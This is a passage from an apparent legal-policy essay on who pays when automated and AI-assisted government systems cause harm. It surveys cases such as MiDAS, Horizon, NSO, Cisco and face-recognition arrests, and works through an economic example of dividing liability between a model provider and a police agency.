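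Crawford and Schultz's test is also much broader than the one Lawson applied. In the detention case, a software firm that sets up its product with the detectives resembles CSG. The model provider hosts the same model for thousands of customers and may not know that this police department exists, so it looks more like the school in *Rendell-Baker*. Their test would still cover the provider, because the model's output directly influenced the arrest. That goes too far, because a company with no part in how an agency makes decisions has little chance to protect anyone's constitutional rights. The test works better for companies that help design the decision process.

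Even then, the theory is of little use where federal agencies are involved, because Section 1983 doesn't cover them. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to allow the equivalent damages claim against a company working for the federal government, so Congress would have to create one.

### Why the officials won

FAST and CSG also argued that state employees, not MiDAS, had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but her file showed changes made within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and labeled "batch", which marks an automatic step. Lawson thought the distinction made little difference anyway, because employees who handled cases used the same logic trees. These required them to find fraud if the claimant hadn't replied, so their review didn't protect those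 claimants.

The companies' other main argument was that the agency had made the final decisions. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan compared CSG to a probation office that advises a judge on sentencing. The judge decides the sentence, but can foreseeably be expected to follow neutral expert advice. The court found FAST's argument stronger, because FAST may have had very little control over the agency's policies, but left the question for a jury. These rulings let the claims continue without finding either company liable.

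Officials had less success at first. In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let the due process claim against them proceed. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the court found that officials should have known people have a right to a hearing before the state cuts off their benefits. It rejected the claims that the officials had treated the plaintiffs unequally or seized their property unconstitutionally.

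In June 2023 the same court gave Moffett-Massey and Geskey qualified immunity (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.). By then, Lawson had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, so the appeal concerned only four people. The evidence also now showed that all four had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The state took their money or refused them new benefits months or years later, after sending notices that explained how to appeal. The judges found no earlier case that clearly prohibited this, and did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

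That reading of the precedents was defensible, but it made the result depend on which victims were left in the case. Someone whose current benefits MiDAS had cut off without a hearing would have had a much stronger claim.

The plaintiffs' bankruptcies gave the vendors another defence. Cahoo, Mendyk and Cole had all gone bankrupt owing money to the agency, and none had listed the lawsuit among her assets. FAST and CSG argued that the three women therefore no longer owned their claims. Lawson agreed about Cahoo's claim, but gave her until trial to get it back from her bankruptcy trustee. Mendyk and Cole had also signed agreements in 2017 admitting to fraud, although Mendyk maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake.

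| Defendant in *Cahoo* | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| FAST, SAS and CSG, on injury and warranty claims | Won in 2018 | No physical injury; no warranty made to the plaintiffs |
| The companies' employees | Won in 2018 | For nearly all, the complaint didn't say what each had done |
| Three agency managers | Won in 2021 | No evidence that they approved the unconstitutional policies or forms |
| Moffett-Massey and Geskey | Lost in 2019 and 2021, won in 2023 | Qualified immunity |
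| FAST and CSG, on the due process claim | Lost motions to end it in 2020 and 2021; claim still pending in June 2023 | A jury could find that they helped cause the harm |

One of the five original plaintiffs, Hyon Pak, lost his claims against every defendant in 2021. He had received an older questionnaire that explained the accusation properly, and an employee had used his answers to decide his case.

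### The case against the state

In 2015, Grant Bauserman and two other claimants instead sued the agency in Michigan's own courts for violating the due process clause of the state constitution. The parties first spent years arguing about deadlines. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month limit for such claims ran from the date the state took the claimant's money. The ruling allowed Bauserman's claim to proceed but excluded many others.

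On July 26, 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* that people can get damages from the state for such a constitutional violation, with two exceptions. They can't if the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for such claims, says in its guide *Michigan* that governmental immunity is no defence. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that the court had never before allowed damages of this kind.

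Less than three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people qualified (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), so the average was about $6,700 each before legal fees. The claimants' lawyer, Michael Pitt, said that everyone would receive "more than 100 percent of their losses" and that people who had suffered a traumatic event would get substantially more (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*).

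If so, that is a good result for the 3,000, though Pitt was describing his own settlement. But the 3,000 were fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused. The settlement covered only people who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard, and the 2019 ruling had reduced that group. Some of the others had their findings reversed in the *Zynda* review, but a reversal doesn't compensate them for the years they were treated as fraudsters.

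The plaintiffs in *Bauserman* succeeded where those in *Cahoo* struggled because they sued the state itself. They did not have to show that a particular official should have known the law, or that a vendor's work was close enough to the state's. In a state that does not allow such suits, a victim might have recovered nothing.

### The federal personnel breach

A case about stolen records shows how a settlement can divide the cost between an agency and its contractor. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in 2015 that hackers had stolen the records of about 21.5 million people, many of whom had undergone background checks for government jobs. They had used login details stolen from KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that did these checks. OPM initially offered free fraud monitoring for 18 months or three years, according to the D.C. Circuit opinion reproduced by Cetient,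 a legal research site.

A trial judge dismissed the victims' lawsuits in 2017, but the D.C. Circuit revived the main claims in 2019. The Privacy Act lets people recover actual damages when a federal agency wilfully breaks the Act's rules on personal records. The Privacy Act claim could go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that OPM had ignored years of warnings from its own inspector general. KeyPoint couldn't use the Yearsley defence because the plaintiffs alleged that it had broken security standards in its contract.

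In 2022 a judge approved a $63 million settlement, under which people who could document a loss from the breach could claim between $700 and $10,000. The government paid $60 million and KeyPoint's successor, Peraton, paid $3 million, just under 5% of the total. The parties negotiated these shares, and no court decided how much each side was to blame. The government had run the network and ignored the warnings, so it is reasonable that it paid more. It is much less clear whether 5% was a fair share for a company whose stolen login details had let the hackers in.

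### The Post Office and Fujitsu

From 1999 the British Post Office, which the government owns, used an accounting system called Horizon that the technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran. Horizon had bugs that could make money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran the branches repay these shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in Horizon cases, including some brought by other prosecutors.

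Both Fujitsu and the Post Office had reason to doubt the system. Fujitsu's engineers knew about bugs and could change branch accounts remotely, and its employees gave evidence supporting the prosecutions. The Post Office received complaints for years but insisted that the system was reliable, and it decided whom to prosecute.

In 2019 the Post Office settled a lawsuit by 555 sub-postmasters for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them about £20,000 each on average. Fujitsu was not a defendant. The government later set up or funded much larger compensation schemes, and Parliament quashed many of the convictions by statute in 2024. By the end of 2025, public compensation had passed £1.2 billion.

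Fujitsu told Parliament in January 2024 that it had a "moral obligation" to contribute to the compensation, but wanted to wait for the findings of a public inquiry. Two years later it had contributed nothing. It is reasonable to wait for the inquiry before settling the final share, but that doesn't justify paying nothing in the meantime, since the company had already accepted that it owed something. Taxpayers have in effect been lending Fujitsu its share.

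### Comparing who paid

In all three cases, the public paid most or all of the known compensation. This doesn't prove the agencies were more at fault, because governments are easy to identify, can't easily go out of business, and face political pressure to compensate large groups of victims. The vendors may also have given up fees or paid confidential settlements.

Three prominent cases don't show how often vendors avoid paying. Each involved thousands of people, which attracted lawyers, journalists and auditors. But someone jailed for a week because of a bad AI-written summary may never learn that AI was involved. None of the three systems was a general-purpose AI model, so the cases also don't show how a court would treat one.

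| Payer | Amount | Delay | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Michigan | $20 million | More than 8 years from lawsuit to final approval | Due process under the state constitution |
| FAST and CSG | No reported award | Claims still pending after 6 years | Section 1983, as state actors |
| US government, for OPM | $60 million | About 7 years from the announcement of the breach | Privacy Act; settled |
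| Peraton, for KeyPoint | $3 million | About 7 years from the announcement of the breach | Negligence and other claims; settled |
| Post Office and British government | More than £1.2 billion by the end of 2025 | About 20 years from Horizon's launch to the first large settlement | Civil claims, quashed convictions and public compensation schemes |
| Fujitsu | Nothing towards compensation by January 2026 | Two years after accepting a moral obligation | No court order |

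## What happened to vendors of surveillance technology?

When automated systems wrongly accused people of fraud or theft, the companies behind them mostly avoided paying, partly because a public body had made the decisions. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, made a similar argument when the messaging service WhatsApp sued it in 2019. NSO lost, and a California jury ordered it to pay about $168 million, though the judge later cut this to about $4.4 million. Suppliers of ordinary police technology have faced less litigation, because people whom the police wrongly arrest usually sue the police.

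### NSO's claim to immunity

NSO licenses Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over a phone and lets the operator read messages, track the owner's movements and listen through the microphone. WhatsApp alleged that NSO had sent malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones and other devices. NSO answered that governments ran Pegasus themselves and that it only gave them "advice and technical support" in setting it up. NSO argued that it had therefore acted as an agent of foreign states and should share the immunity that American courts give foreign officials.

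Writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, Judge Danielle Forrest rejected NSO's claim to immunity in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2021). By statute, a company shares a foreign state's immunity only if it is an organ of that state or the state owns most of it. NSO was a private company with several governments as customers. Forrest didn't need to decide who ran Pegasus, because even if NSO's customers ran it, as NSO said, that would not make NSO part of a state. The State Department had also never recommended this kind of immunity for a foreign private company. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023.

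The ruling does not affect the Yearsley defence, which protects companies working for the United States. It is hard to reconcile with a 2000 decision in which the Fourth Circuit gave immunity to an American security firm that had followed Saudi Arabia's instructions to deny a woman a post. Forrest doubted how much of the Fourth Circuit's reasoning still holds.

NSO benefited from claiming immunity even though it lost, because it could appeal before trial and its appeals lasted more than two years. Since the GEO Group case, American contractors relying on Yearsley no longer have that advantage.

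### Who operated Pegasus?

The evidence showed that NSO did much more than give advice. It took WhatsApp's software apart and built a modified version of the app, which customers used to deliver Pegasus. According to a WhatsApp filing made public in November 2024, NSO's own employees testified that a customer only had to enter a target's phone number, and NSO's system did the rest.

Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, says NSO executives admitted at trial that the company had used WhatsApp to install spyware on up to tens of thousands of people's devices, and had continued after WhatsApp sued. The firm was celebrating its own victory, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2025) broadly supports this account, describing how NSO repeatedly redesigned its software to get around WhatsApp's security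 fixes. NSO's head of research answered "this is our business" when a lawyer asked whether the company still worked on this.

Governments chose whom to spy on, and NSO built and maintained the spyware they used. In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not have to decide how much each had contributed. She held NSO liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against breaking into computers. The Act also covers anyone who conspires to break in, so NSO was liable even if, as it argued, its clients operated the spyware. Hamilton also found that NSO had violated California's equivalent law and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO owed those duties to WhatsApp regardless of what any government did with the information it obtained.

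NSO also hurt its case by withholding evidence. It produced Pegasus code from only one server and let only Israeli citizens view it, in Israel. As a sanction, Hamilton treated it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's servers in California, which NSO disputed. An AI provider that refused to hand over its logs in the detention case would risk a similar sanction, but the man's lawsuit would first have to get far enough for the court to order the provider to produce them.

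### The award and the injunction

In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of its staff's response, plus $167,254,000 in punitive damages. *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (MLex, 2025) reports that in October Judge Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to $4,002,471, with a new trial as the alternative. *US court bars NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (Chapman, 2025) reports that she found NSO's conduct fell short of the "particularly egregious" standard needed to support the jury's figure. The reduced award is nine times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would satisfy the Constitution.

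The total has little to do with the harm Pegasus caused. The damages trial concerned only WhatsApp's own loss, which was mostly its engineers' time, and Hamilton kept the jury from learning who the 1,400 targets were or what they did for a living. If the law ties punitive damages to compensation, and the plaintiff is a company that lost some working hours, the defendant will pay little even for outrageous conduct.

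The injunction could cost NSO far more. It bars the company from using WhatsApp to install spyware, reverse-engineering the app or creating new accounts, and requires it to delete related code. NSO had argued that this would "force NSO out of business", and called the damage "catastrophic", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. Hamilton excluded NSO's government customers from the injunction because they weren't parties to the case, which let her restrict NSO without telling any foreign state how to investigate crime.

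Enforcing the injunction has been harder. Hamilton refused to suspend it during NSO's appeal, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025). But *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reported that in October she refused to punish NSO for allegedly violating it. A WhatsApp investigator had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that WhatsApp associated with NSO. WhatsApp would not fully explain how he had found them, because spyware makers could use that information to hide better. Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail and had not provided clear and convincing evidence.

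Apple dropped a lawsuit against NSO Group similar to WhatsApp's in September 2024 because disclosures in the case could have exposed its own security methods, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. Apple and WhatsApp had expert investigators and large legal budgets, which an ordinary person trying to prove that a vendor's software caused an arrest does not have.

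NSO's appeal to the Ninth Circuit challenges the liability findings, the injunction and the damages. The parties were still filing briefs after May, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ, partners file amicus brief to protect encryption from Pegasus spyware* (2026) reports that the committee and ten other groups asked the court to keep the injunction.

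### The people under surveillance

None of WhatsApp's award goes to the people NSO's customers spied on. Several of them brought their own suits, but American judges had dismissed three of these suits by September 2024, mainly because the plaintiffs and the events had too little connection to the United States.

One lawsuit came from journalists at El Faro, a news organisation in El Salvador whose staff suffered at least 226 Pegasus infections between June 2020 and November 2021. An appeals court revived their case, but a California judge dismissed it again on September 30, 2026. The Knight Institute, which represents them, says in *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* that they plan to appeal. The journalists, whose sources may have been exposed, are still arguing about where they can sue, while a messaging company has won compensation for its engineers'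 wages.

Suing the government that bought the spyware can be just as difficult. In 2017 a US federal appeals court refused to let an American citizen sue Ethiopia for infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. British law, by contrast, removes a foreign state's immunity for personal injuries caused by acts in the United Kingdom, so in 2022 the English High Court let a Saudi satirist living in London sue Saudi Arabia over Pegasus.

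### Cisco and China's Golden Shield

NSO was liable for misusing someone else's computers. A harder case is a vendor that designs its product to serve a customer's unlawful purpose but doesn't break into any computers itself. Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, accused the American network-equipment maker Cisco of doing this.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent in the US Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations. By their account, the Chinese Communist Party turned to American companies to build the "Golden Shield", a national surveillance system, because Chinese engineers lacked the expertise. Cisco allegedly promised to tailor its product to the campaign against Falun Gong, and its engineers in California built, maintained and upgraded tools that identified believers from their internet activity. Chinese officials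 allegedly used the system to find, arrest and torture thousands of people. The plaintiffs first sued in 2011, but no court tested these allegations at trial.

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ended most of the case by six votes to three. The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. In 2004 the Court had said that judges might sometimes create new kinds of claim under it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that judges may never do so, because creating claims is Congress's job and these cases always involve foreign policy. A company therefore can't be sued for helping with a violation when there is no claim for the violation itself.

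One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The Court held that the word doesn't include people who only help the torturer. Justices Kagan and Jackson, who dissented on the older statute, agreed with that result. Only Justice Sotomayor would have allowed both kinds of claim.

Very little remains of aiding-and-abetting claims against vendors under these two laws. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* notes that the Alien Tort Statute still covers three historically recognised claims. These concern piracy and violations of ambassadors' rights and of safe conduct, so they don't help someone whom the police tracked online. The torture statute can still be used against an individual who orders torture. The decision also reduces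 the pressure on vendors to settle. Barrett's opinion acknowledges that few plaintiffs had won final judgments under the Alien Tort Statute, but many had obtained large settlements.

Congress could still pass a law making helpers liable, as it did in 2016 for certain terrorist attacks. But in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that, under that law, social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by offering the group responsible the same services as everyone else. A provider that sells one general-purpose model to all its customers would make the same argument. That argument would be less convincing if the provider had trained a version to find members of a banned religion.

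The two outcomes are hard to defend together, although the Court's point about the separation of powers is reasonable. NSO lost because a statute covers conspirators and an American company owned the servers. Cisco allegedly helped cause harm at least as grave, but it won because no statute covered helpers. A vendor that knowingly designs a tool for persecution may now face less legal risk in the United States than one that violates another company's terms of service.

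### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

The real cases closest to the detention example involve software that compares a picture of a suspect with a database of faces. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. State police had run a blurry image from the shop's camera through the software, which returned his old driver's licence photograph.

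Several organisations contributed to the mistake. DataWorks Plus supplied the software, which included algorithms from the Japanese firm NEC and from Rank One Computing. The state police ran the search. The Detroit detective received a sheet with a warning in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. The detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had only watched the video picked him out.

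The witness's identification was much weaker evidence than it looked. The software looks for someone who resembles the person in the picture, so a witness comparing the same picture with a line-up is quite likely to choose the same face, which means the second check largely repeated the first.

Williams spent about 30 hours in custody and sued the city and police officials. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, change its rules and audit its older cases. Officers may no longer arrest someone or hold a photo line-up based on a match alone. None of the software companies was a defendant. Suing the city and police instead may have been better for everyone else in Detroit, because only the police could change how they used the matches.

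Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that federal judge S. Chad Meredith let Vizcay Osorio's suit against the detective continue. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused the detective qualified immunity at this stage.

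Osorio alleges that the department's own policy treated matches only as leads. That policy helps him show that the detective should have known better, but it could also protect the city under Section 1983. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts and usually can't by itself clearly establish a right for later cases, but it makes it harder for an officer to argue that new software changes the old rule about probable cause.

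More suits have followed. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* that her complaint alleges the police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating it.

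In June 2026 Robert Dillon, a Florida man, sued several law-enforcement agencies, alleging that AI facial recognition led to his wrongful arrest (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful*, 2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The real number is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants that they used facial recognition.

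In a case in Reno, Nevada, the facial recognition match came from a private security system. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, identifies police training as the main issue. The software's maker may have had no dealings with the police.

The reported defendants in these newer cases are police agencies, cities and officers, and plaintiffs have good reasons to leave the vendors out. The police made the arrest, and their failure to check is easy to explain to a jury. A plaintiff who wins under Section 1983 can also recover legal fees. A claim against the vendor would require expert evidence about the software, and the vendor would point to the warning on the printout. The vendors' absence from these suits therefore doesn't prove that a court would clear them.

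### Must the police check what they buy?

Courts and regulators in Britain and Canada have considered what an agency must find out about its supplier. In 2017 and 2018, South Wales Police used NEC software to compare faces in Cardiff crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, challenged the practice.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over where to use facial recognition cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. The police had not adequately assessed the effect on privacy, and they had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

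British law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. The police couldn't examine the data behind the software because NEC treated it as a trade secret. The judges thought NEC's position was understandable but held that the police's duty was "non-delegable". An agency that cannot get the information it needs from a vendor must test the product some other way or not use it.

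The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges got a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no damages. The ruling led South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police to commission tests from the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023 that the software showed significant differences between groups at a looser setting but not at the stricter ones. The police control that setting, and a vendor's general promise of fairness would not have helped them choose it.

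In February 2021, Canada's privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview AI had broken Canadian privacy law by collecting images of people's faces without consent. The American company had copied billions of photographs from websites to build a face-search engine. That June, the federal commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, had also broken the law by using the service. In the commissioner's view, a government institution cannot collect personal information from a company that obtained it unlawfully.

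The RCMP disagreed, arguing that the Privacy Act did not expressly require it to check whether a private supplier had a legal basis for collecting data, and that such a duty would be unreasonable. It still agreed to improve how it reviewed new technology. The commissioner asked Parliament to make the duty to check explicit in law.

The RCMP had a fair point about the wording of the Act, and a police force can't audit every database it consults. But its argument is much less persuasive for Clearview, whose whole product was a collection of strangers' photographs. Anyone who asked where the photographs came from would have seen the problem. The RCMP also wrongly told the commissioner at first that it wasn't using Clearview, and it could not account for most of its searches. A sensible duty would require an agency to ask obvious questions about a supplier and record the answers.

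### Plate readers, gunshot detectors and weapon scanners

Automatic licence-plate readers have led to mistakes similar to the confusion of surnames. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and four girls at gunpoint after a plate reader flagged her car as stolen. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. The device had read the number correctly, and the officers could have seen at a glance that the car wasn't a motorcycle. The city paid $1.9 million in 2024.

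In an older case, from 2009, a license plate reader in San Francisco misread one digit on Denise Green's plate, and officers ordered her out of her car at gunpoint without checking the number. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unreasonable. The city later paid $495,000, although the technology had made the first mistake.

Newer lawsuits over license plate readers from Flock Safety, a large supplier, have also targeted the customer. Two drivers sued Norfolk, Virginia, in 2024, arguing that its camera network amounted to an unconstitutional search. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate data with police in other states. Flock runs the system used for sharing, but the city decided whom to share with.

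A company that supplies gunshot detectors may also help operate them. ShotSpotter's microphones record loud noises, its software classifies them, and its employees review the result before alerting police. Michael Williams, who isn't related to the Detroit plaintiff, spent almost a year in a Chicago jail on a murder charge that relied partly on ShotSpotter evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charge, and in 2022 he sued the city and its officers but not the company.

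Silvon Simmons, whom police shot in 2016 and accused of firing first, sued ShotSpotter and the city of Rochester, New York. His lawyers alleged that the company had revised its count of the shots after the police contacted it. This complaint concerned how the vendor's own staff handled evidence in one case, which is much easier to separate from a police decision than a general complaint about inaccurate software.

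In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, whose weapon scanners screen students and other visitors, of exaggerating in its advertising how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The complaint described a student who carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner at school and stabbed another student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order restricts the company's claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts, but provided no compensation for anyone hurt.

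A false alarm in Baltimore County, Maryland, was harder to blame on one party. In October 2025 Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a teenager who had been holding a bag of crisps. School security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know it had been cancelled and called for police, who handcuffed the boy. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, which is fair as a description of its own part, since it sends pictures for people to check. But a vendor that sells rapid alerts can foresee that someone will act on one before hearing it has been cancelled, and could make the cancellation impossible to miss.

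### When do vendors end up liable?

In these cases, courts and regulators mostly acted against vendors for operating a harmful system or breaking a duty of their own, and seldom for a customer's decision.

| Vendor | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Misused WhatsApp's servers and broke its terms | About $4.4 million and an injunction, both on appeal |
| Cisco | Allegedly tailored a system to religious persecution | Won in 2026 because the plaintiffs had no claim under either statute |
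| Clearview AI | Collected faces without consent | Adverse findings in Canada, European fines and an American settlement |
| Evolv | Allegedly misled customers about its scanners | Order restricting its advertising |
| Suppliers of the tools in the Detroit, Aurora and San Francisco cases | None in those settlements | The cities paid |

Clearview is the clearest example of a vendor with legal duties separate from its customers'. Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave a nationwide class a 23% stake in Clearview. The stake was then valued at roughly $50 million, and class members did not have to show that any police department had misused a match. In Britain, Clearview argued that privacy law did not apply to it because its customers were foreign law-enforcement agencies. A tribunal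 rejected that argument in October 2025, much as the Ninth Circuit had rejected NSO's.

The vendors with the most control over a system were not always the ones that faced claims or paid compensation. Fujitsu ran Horizon itself but had paid no compensation by January 2026. A vendor that operates a system may pay nothing if nobody sues it. In Michigan, claims went ahead against two vendors even though the decisions were largely the agency's.

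Cisco is a more serious exception. The plaintiffs complained about the company's own design work and its alleged knowledge of what that work was for, yet they had no claim under either statute. In France, by contrast, investigating judges in 2021 charged the surveillance company Amesys and several executives with complicity in torture, over a system it had sold to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. The charges don't establish guilt, but French criminal law at least allows a court to consider whether a supplier knowingly helped its customer commit a crime.

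The pattern would also be awkward to apply to a hosted AI model. The provider runs the model on its own servers, so it operates the system in a way that a seller of plate readers may not. But NSO was liable for breaking into computers, while the provider in the detention case only processed files that the police already had. To recover damages from the provider, the man would have to show that it owed him a duty, such as a duty to test for confused identities, and that it broke that duty. If the provider had never promised or been required to run such a test, he would have to persuade a court that ordinary care included it.

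## Which division of liability makes both sides take care?

The cost of a test for confused identities partly determines whether ordinary care includes it. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Economists later asked which legal rules would lead people to take such precautions before a judge found them careless.

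In his influential book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. *Post-Katrina Reconstruction Liability* (Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer, 2006) lists the three ways he thought the law could do this: make accidents rarer and less severe, spread the losses that still occur, and keep its own procedures cheap. To achieve the first, the loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined this test, assigning the loss to whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the comparison.

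Nobody in the detention case fits that description well, because the provider is better placed to make the comparison and the agency is better placed to act on it.

In the 1980s the economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the mathematics, distinguishing accidents that only one party can prevent from those that both can make less likely. The usual example of the second kind is a driver and a pedestrian, but similar reasoning applies to two organisations that together endanger a third person. If both can reduce the harm, finding the least-cost avoider isn't enough, because the other party's precautions may still be worth paying for.

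### A worked example

Suppose a provider's model and an agency's use of it lead to ten wrongful detentions a year, each causing $100,000 of harm. The provider can halve the number of wrongful detentions by spending $200,000 a year on testing and correcting the model. The agency can halve whatever number remains by spending $150,000 a year on having officers compare dates of birth before every arrest. These figures are invented to show how each rule works. The last two columns show what each side would pay, including the cost of its own precautions, if the law made them share the harm equally.

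| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total cost | Provider pays | Agency pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Provider only | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | $450,000 | $250,000 |
| Agency only | $150,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Both | $350,000 | $250,000 | $600,000 | $325,000 | $275,000 |

The agency is the least-cost avoider here, since its check alone lowers the total cost to $650,000, while the provider's test alone lowers it only to $700,000. But the total cost is lowest when both take care.

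If neither side is liable, neither has a financial reason to do anything, and ten people a year bear the whole million.

Suppose the law makes both sides strictly liable in equal shares. If neither is taking care, either can save money by starting. But once one has started, the other does better by doing nothing, because it pays the full price of its own precaution and keeps only half of what the precaution saves. When the agency is already checking dates of birth, the provider pays $250,000 if it skips the test and $325,000 if it runs it. When the provider is already testing, the agency pays $250,000 without the check and $275,000 with it. So there are two stable outcomes, and in each only one side takes care.

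The provider and the agency would also much rather leave the care to the other. Each may therefore wait for the other to act first while the detentions continue.

Changing the shares doesn't solve this. When the agency is careful, the provider's test prevents another $250,000 of harm for $200,000, so the provider will run it only if it bears at least 80% of the loss. When the provider is careful, the agency's check prevents $250,000 of harm for $150,000, so the agency needs to bear at least 60%. The two shares would have to add up to at least 140%. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result for teams that share what they produce. A legislature could make the total exceed 100% by imposing a fine in addition to the victim's compensation, though fining a federal agency mostly moves money from one public account to another.

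A negligence rule avoids the problem because the shares depend on what each side did. Suppose courts expect the provider to test and the agency to check. If only one of them falls short, it pays for the whole loss, and if both do, they split it. A provider that skips the test while the agency checks now pays $500,000 in damages to save $200,000. An agency that skips the check while the provider tests pays $500,000 to save $150,000. Taking care is also cheaper for each side if the other is careless, so neither has to guess what the other will do. Both take care, and the total falls to $600,000.

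That total still includes five wrongful detentions every two years. Under a pure negligence rule nobody compensates those people, because nobody was careless. But the law could make either side compensate them, and both sides would still have reason to take care. If the provider had to pay, it would spend $200,000 on testing and $250,000 on damages, which is still less than the $500,000 it would owe for skipping the test. If the agency had to pay, taking care would leave it with a bill of $400,000 instead of $500,000.

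Most American states already come fairly close to this rule, since their courts divide fault between wrongdoers by how careless each was. But the victim often can't sue the agency for its share.

### If the agency is immune

Suppose the agency is federal and the discretionary function exception protects its decision not to require a check. Under a negligence rule, the provider runs its test and then owes nothing more. The agency requires no check, and the total cost is $700,000, of which the detained people bear $500,000.

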